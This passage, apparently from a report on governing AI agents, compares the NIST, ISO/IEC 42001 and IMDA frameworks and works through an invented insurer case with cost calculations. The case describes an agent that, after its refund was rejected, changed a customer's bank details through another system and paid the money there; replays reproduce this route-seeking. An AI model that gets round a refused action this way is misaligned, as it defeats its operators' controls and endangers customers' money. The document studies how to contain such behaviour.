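NIST deliberately leaves limits, deadlines and a fixed order of steps out of its framework because organisations of every kind use it. A company could follow the framework and still have no rule for responding to an incident report. NIST is also revising the 2023 version. In a separate report on monitoring AI after deployment, NIST (2026) notes repeated calls for more guidance, so the official advice is still incomplete on monitoring, where adopters need it most.

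ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the management system around AI, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. Unlike with NIST's framework, a company can hire an outside auditor to certify that it complies. The standard requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but each organisation has to judge whether a supplier's warning counts as a significant change. A certificate is evidence that the company has a working process, but not that a particular agent is safe, so a customer who receives one in a sales pitch should still ask about the agent.

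Singapore's framework is the most practical of the three for companies that run agents. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software to instructions that a model may not follow, and recommends refusing an action by default when the person who should approve it can't be reached. It suggests a fresh review after events such as model updates, worse performance or new regulation. The list doesn't include a supplier's report of an incident elsewhere, though it is only illustrative. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents even though the framework is voluntary.

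Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick gives similar but briefer advice in TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026). She recommends tying safety measures to the risk tier of each use, so that riskier uses automatically get more protection while regulators catch up. She also suggests adding an independent assessment to procurement and asking whether every use needs a frontier model. Both suggestions are good, but few small companies can commission their own assessment. They can still read the published ones. A cheaper model also isn't always safer, as GPT-6 Sol's vulnerability to planted instructions showed.

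| Part of the policy | Established practice | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in warnings | using public incident reports to assess risk (NIST) | logging appeals, ratings and withdrawals too, and merging repeats |
| Permissions | tiers by severity and reversibility, with limits that software enforces (IMDA) | anyone may cut an agent's permissions, but only an outsider to the team may restore them |
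| Reviews | a new review after a significant change (ISO/IEC 42001, IMDA) | treating a relevant, confirmed warning as such a change |
| Restrictions | checking containment before an agent resumes (the three US agencies) | an expiry date, with a rule for what happens if nobody acts |
| Oversight | watching for careless approvals (IMDA) | numerical limits that stop growth automatically |

"Established" here means that respected bodies recommend a practice, not that anyone has proved it works. IMDA's examples mostly come from the companies that carried out the practices, which had little reason to report their failures. There is even less evidence for the proposals, because no company has reported trying the whole set. A company that adopts the policy should treat its first year as a trial and drop whatever only creates paperwork.

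### An insurer's quarter

An invented example shows how the parts of the policy work together. An insurer receives 300 household claims a day. Its claims agent reads each claim, checks it against the customer's insurance policy, and pays about 180 small ones by itself. Adjusters decide the other 120 using the agent's summaries, which leaves them a combined six spare hours a day. The agent can also update customers' bank details. In the last week of the quarter, the insurer plans to give the agent motor claims as well, and then to lay off two adjusters.

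In the second week, the chief executive of the model's supplier publishes an essay asking the industry to slow down. The claims manager logs it and goes through the five questions. The essay mentions no version, tool or task that resembles hers, so the agent carries on as before. But losing two adjusters would be hard to reverse, so she asks for a review before that happens. This takes her 15 minutes. When three newspapers discuss the essay over the following days, she adds the links to the same entry.

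An incident notice arrives in the fifth week. At another company, an agent running on the same version of the model tried to issue a refund, and the billing system rejected the request. The agent then changed the customer's bank details through a different system and sent the money there. The insurer's agent runs on the same model, has access to bank details, and does similar short tasks. Because the match is close, the manager switches off automatic payments and record changes that afternoon and sets the restriction to expire in five working days.

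Adjusters now have to release the 180 small payments themselves. At three minutes each, that takes nine hours a day, and they have six. Sixty claims a day have to wait, or 300 over the five days. Clearing them later takes 15 hours of overtime, which costs $750 at $50 an hour, and the delay annoys some customers. Switching off the whole agent would have cost far more, because the adjusters would also have lost their summaries.

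Meanwhile, the insurer's technicians find in the database's own logs that the agent changed bank details 14 times that quarter, each time at the customer's request. They replay the incident 40 times on a copy of the system, and in 3 of those runs the agent responds to a refused payment by trying another route. They block the agent's login from changing bank details, and neither the agent nor the technicians can get past the block. The chief risk officer restores automatic payments on the fifth day. People continue to handle changes to bank details, because the agent made only 14 in weeks of work and automating them saved too little to justify the risk.

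In the ninth week, the supplier suspends the model without notice. The insurer's fallback, from a different supplier, has passed the admission gate for reading and summarising claims but not for paying them. Within an hour, the fallback is producing summaries and the adjusters are again releasing 180 payments a day. Testing a replacement for the main model takes three weeks, during which the adjusters work a combined three hours of overtime a day to keep up.

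By the twelfth week, the replacement has passed its trial, no warning is open, and the motor claims are due to start. They would add six hours of work a day for the adjusters, which is exactly the time they have to spare. But the adjusters are exhausted, and they caught only 11 of the month's 20 planted errors, when they normally catch 16. The higher-volume gate therefore stays shut until the figure has been normal for two months, even though the sales director rightly objects that nothing is wrong with the model.

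The review that the manager asked for in the second week can now also use evidence from the two emergencies. With two fewer adjusters, the insurer would have lost about 12 hours of work a day and couldn't have released the small payments by hand in either emergency. The essay contained no evidence about that and only led her to ask the question before the adjusters had left.

### Is a gate worth its cost?

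Suppose the insurer's gates cost $60,000 a year in testing and staff time. The loss it fears most is that fraudsters learn which claims the agent accepts and take $5 million before anyone notices. The risk officer thinks the gates cut the yearly chance of this from 2% to 0.5%:

expected saving = $5,000,000 × (2% − 0.5%) = $75,000

That is $15,000 more than the gates cost. But all three inputs are guesses, and the result changes easily.

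| If in fact | Expected saving | After the cost of the gates |
|---|---|---|
| the chance falls from 2% to 0.5% | $75,000 | $15,000 gain |
| it falls from 4% to 1% | $150,000 | $90,000 gain |
| it falls from 1% to 0.25% | $37,500 | $22,500 loss |
| it falls only from 2% to 1% | $50,000 | $10,000 loss |
| it falls from 2% to 0.5%, but the loss is $2.5 million | $37,500 | $22,500 loss |

The gates pay for themselves if they lower the chance of disaster by 1.2 percentage points (60,000 ÷ 5,000,000). The insurer won't learn from experience whether they do, because a company is likely to go ten years without a disaster whether its yearly chance of one is 2% or 1%. The probability is 82% in the first case and 90% in the second.

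The insurer still has reason to use the gates when it doesn't know the probability. If the risk officer thinks the starting chance is equally likely to be 1%, 2% or 4%, and the gates always remove three-quarters of the risk, the average saving is $87,500, which is higher than her original estimate. If losing $5 million would bankrupt the insurer, it should be willing to pay more than the expected saving for the gates.

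She should also ask whether a cheaper measure would prevent most of the loss. Suppose a cap on total daily payments would limit the fraud to $1 million. At a 2% chance of fraud, the cap saves $80,000 a year and costs almost nothing. Once it is in place, the gates reduce the chance of a $1 million loss by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth only $15,000. To cover their cost, they would have to save another $45,000 by preventing losses that the cap doesn't affect, such as a leak of medical records. Companies should therefore set hard limits first and then decide how much testing and review to add.

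### Staff who go around the gates

If the approved route is slow, employees may use a chatbot on their own phones. A third of respondents in OneTrust's survey said that staff had used unapproved tools, though that doesn't show whether strict rules were the cause. People also use unapproved tools at companies with few or no rules.

Employees can easily get around a gate on the choice of tool, because anybody can paste a customer's letter into a website. Gates on permissions are hard to get around, since an employee can't give a private chatbot the power to release payments if the payment system rejects its login. Companies should therefore be strict about permissions and decide quickly on requests for tools. They could offer an approved tool that everyone may use for ordinary drafting from the first day, and promise an answer on any other low-risk tool within two working days. If the gatekeeper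 misses that deadline, the request should go to the gatekeeper's manager rather than count as approved.

The experience of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, offers some support for this. IMDA reports that GovTech first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. For the wider rollout, it let users choose a protected environment in which agents can run some commands without asking, and it dropped a complicated set-up that had put people off. These changes made the approved route easier to use without removing the controls. GovTech has published no figures on whether unapproved use fell.

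### Rivals who won't wait

Anna Tavis of New York University describes the competitive problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they held back together. She argues in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (Dunham, 2026) that a company that freezes AI deployment by itself is "basically" surrendering, and that only governments can hold everyone back at once.

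Tavis is right about a complete freeze. But a prisoner's dilemma requires that caution mainly benefits others, and most of an adopter's gates protect the adopter. If the insurer's agent pays fraudulent claims, the insurer loses the money whatever its competitors do, so it has reason to keep the gate. The dilemma does arise when outsiders bear the harm, as when an agent breaks into somebody else's system, and the case for regulation is much stronger there. Tavis also wants companies to pace their deployment rather than rush, and Dunham reports that she expects them to remain responsible when a supplier's product goes wrong.

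Delay still costs money, and the cost test should include it. If handing motor claims to the agent would save $30,000 a month, a two-week delay at a gate costs $15,000 and cancels the whole expected gain from the gates. That loss is a good reason to set deadlines for the people who run a gate and to begin testing before the business wants an answer, but it doesn't justify adding motor claims while the adjusters are missing nearly half the planted errors.

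### A version for a firm without a risk department

Most small firms can't spend $60,000 a year on this and don't need to. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers after security incidents, recommends preparing a containment decision tree, a short plan that sets out what the company can isolate without stopping its work and what doing nothing would cost. A firm with two or three agents can fit this plan on one page.

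The haulage company could manage with six rules:

- One sheet of paper lists each AI use, the model behind it, what it can touch, and how to switch it off.
- The bank and the website enforce the important limits themselves. The bank, for example, sends no payment until a clerk releases it.
- The finance manager, or the IT contractor in her absence, may switch off any agent. It takes both of them to switch it back on.
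- Once a month she spends two hours reading suppliers' notices, looking into a few of the agents' actions, and slipping five wrong invoices into the clerks' queue.
- No agent gets more work while the clerks are missing more errors than usual.
- Twice a year, the two clerks spend an afternoon matching invoices without the agent.

This takes about 40 hours a year, which costs £1,000 at £25 an hour. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a £100,000 loss by more than one percentage point. The finance manager had put that chance at 12% after reading the essay, so the rules would pay for themselves even if they only lowered it to just under 11%.

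Five planted invoices a month are too few to judge the clerks by, because clerks who normally catch 80% will miss two or more of the five about one month in four by chance. She should add up three months of results instead. The same clerks would catch eight or fewer out of 15 by chance only about once in 55 quarters, so if that happens, she should find out what has changed.

A firm of this size can't test a new model the way a bank can, but it can partly make up for this by waiting a few months after a release, reading what outside testers have found, and giving the model less to do.
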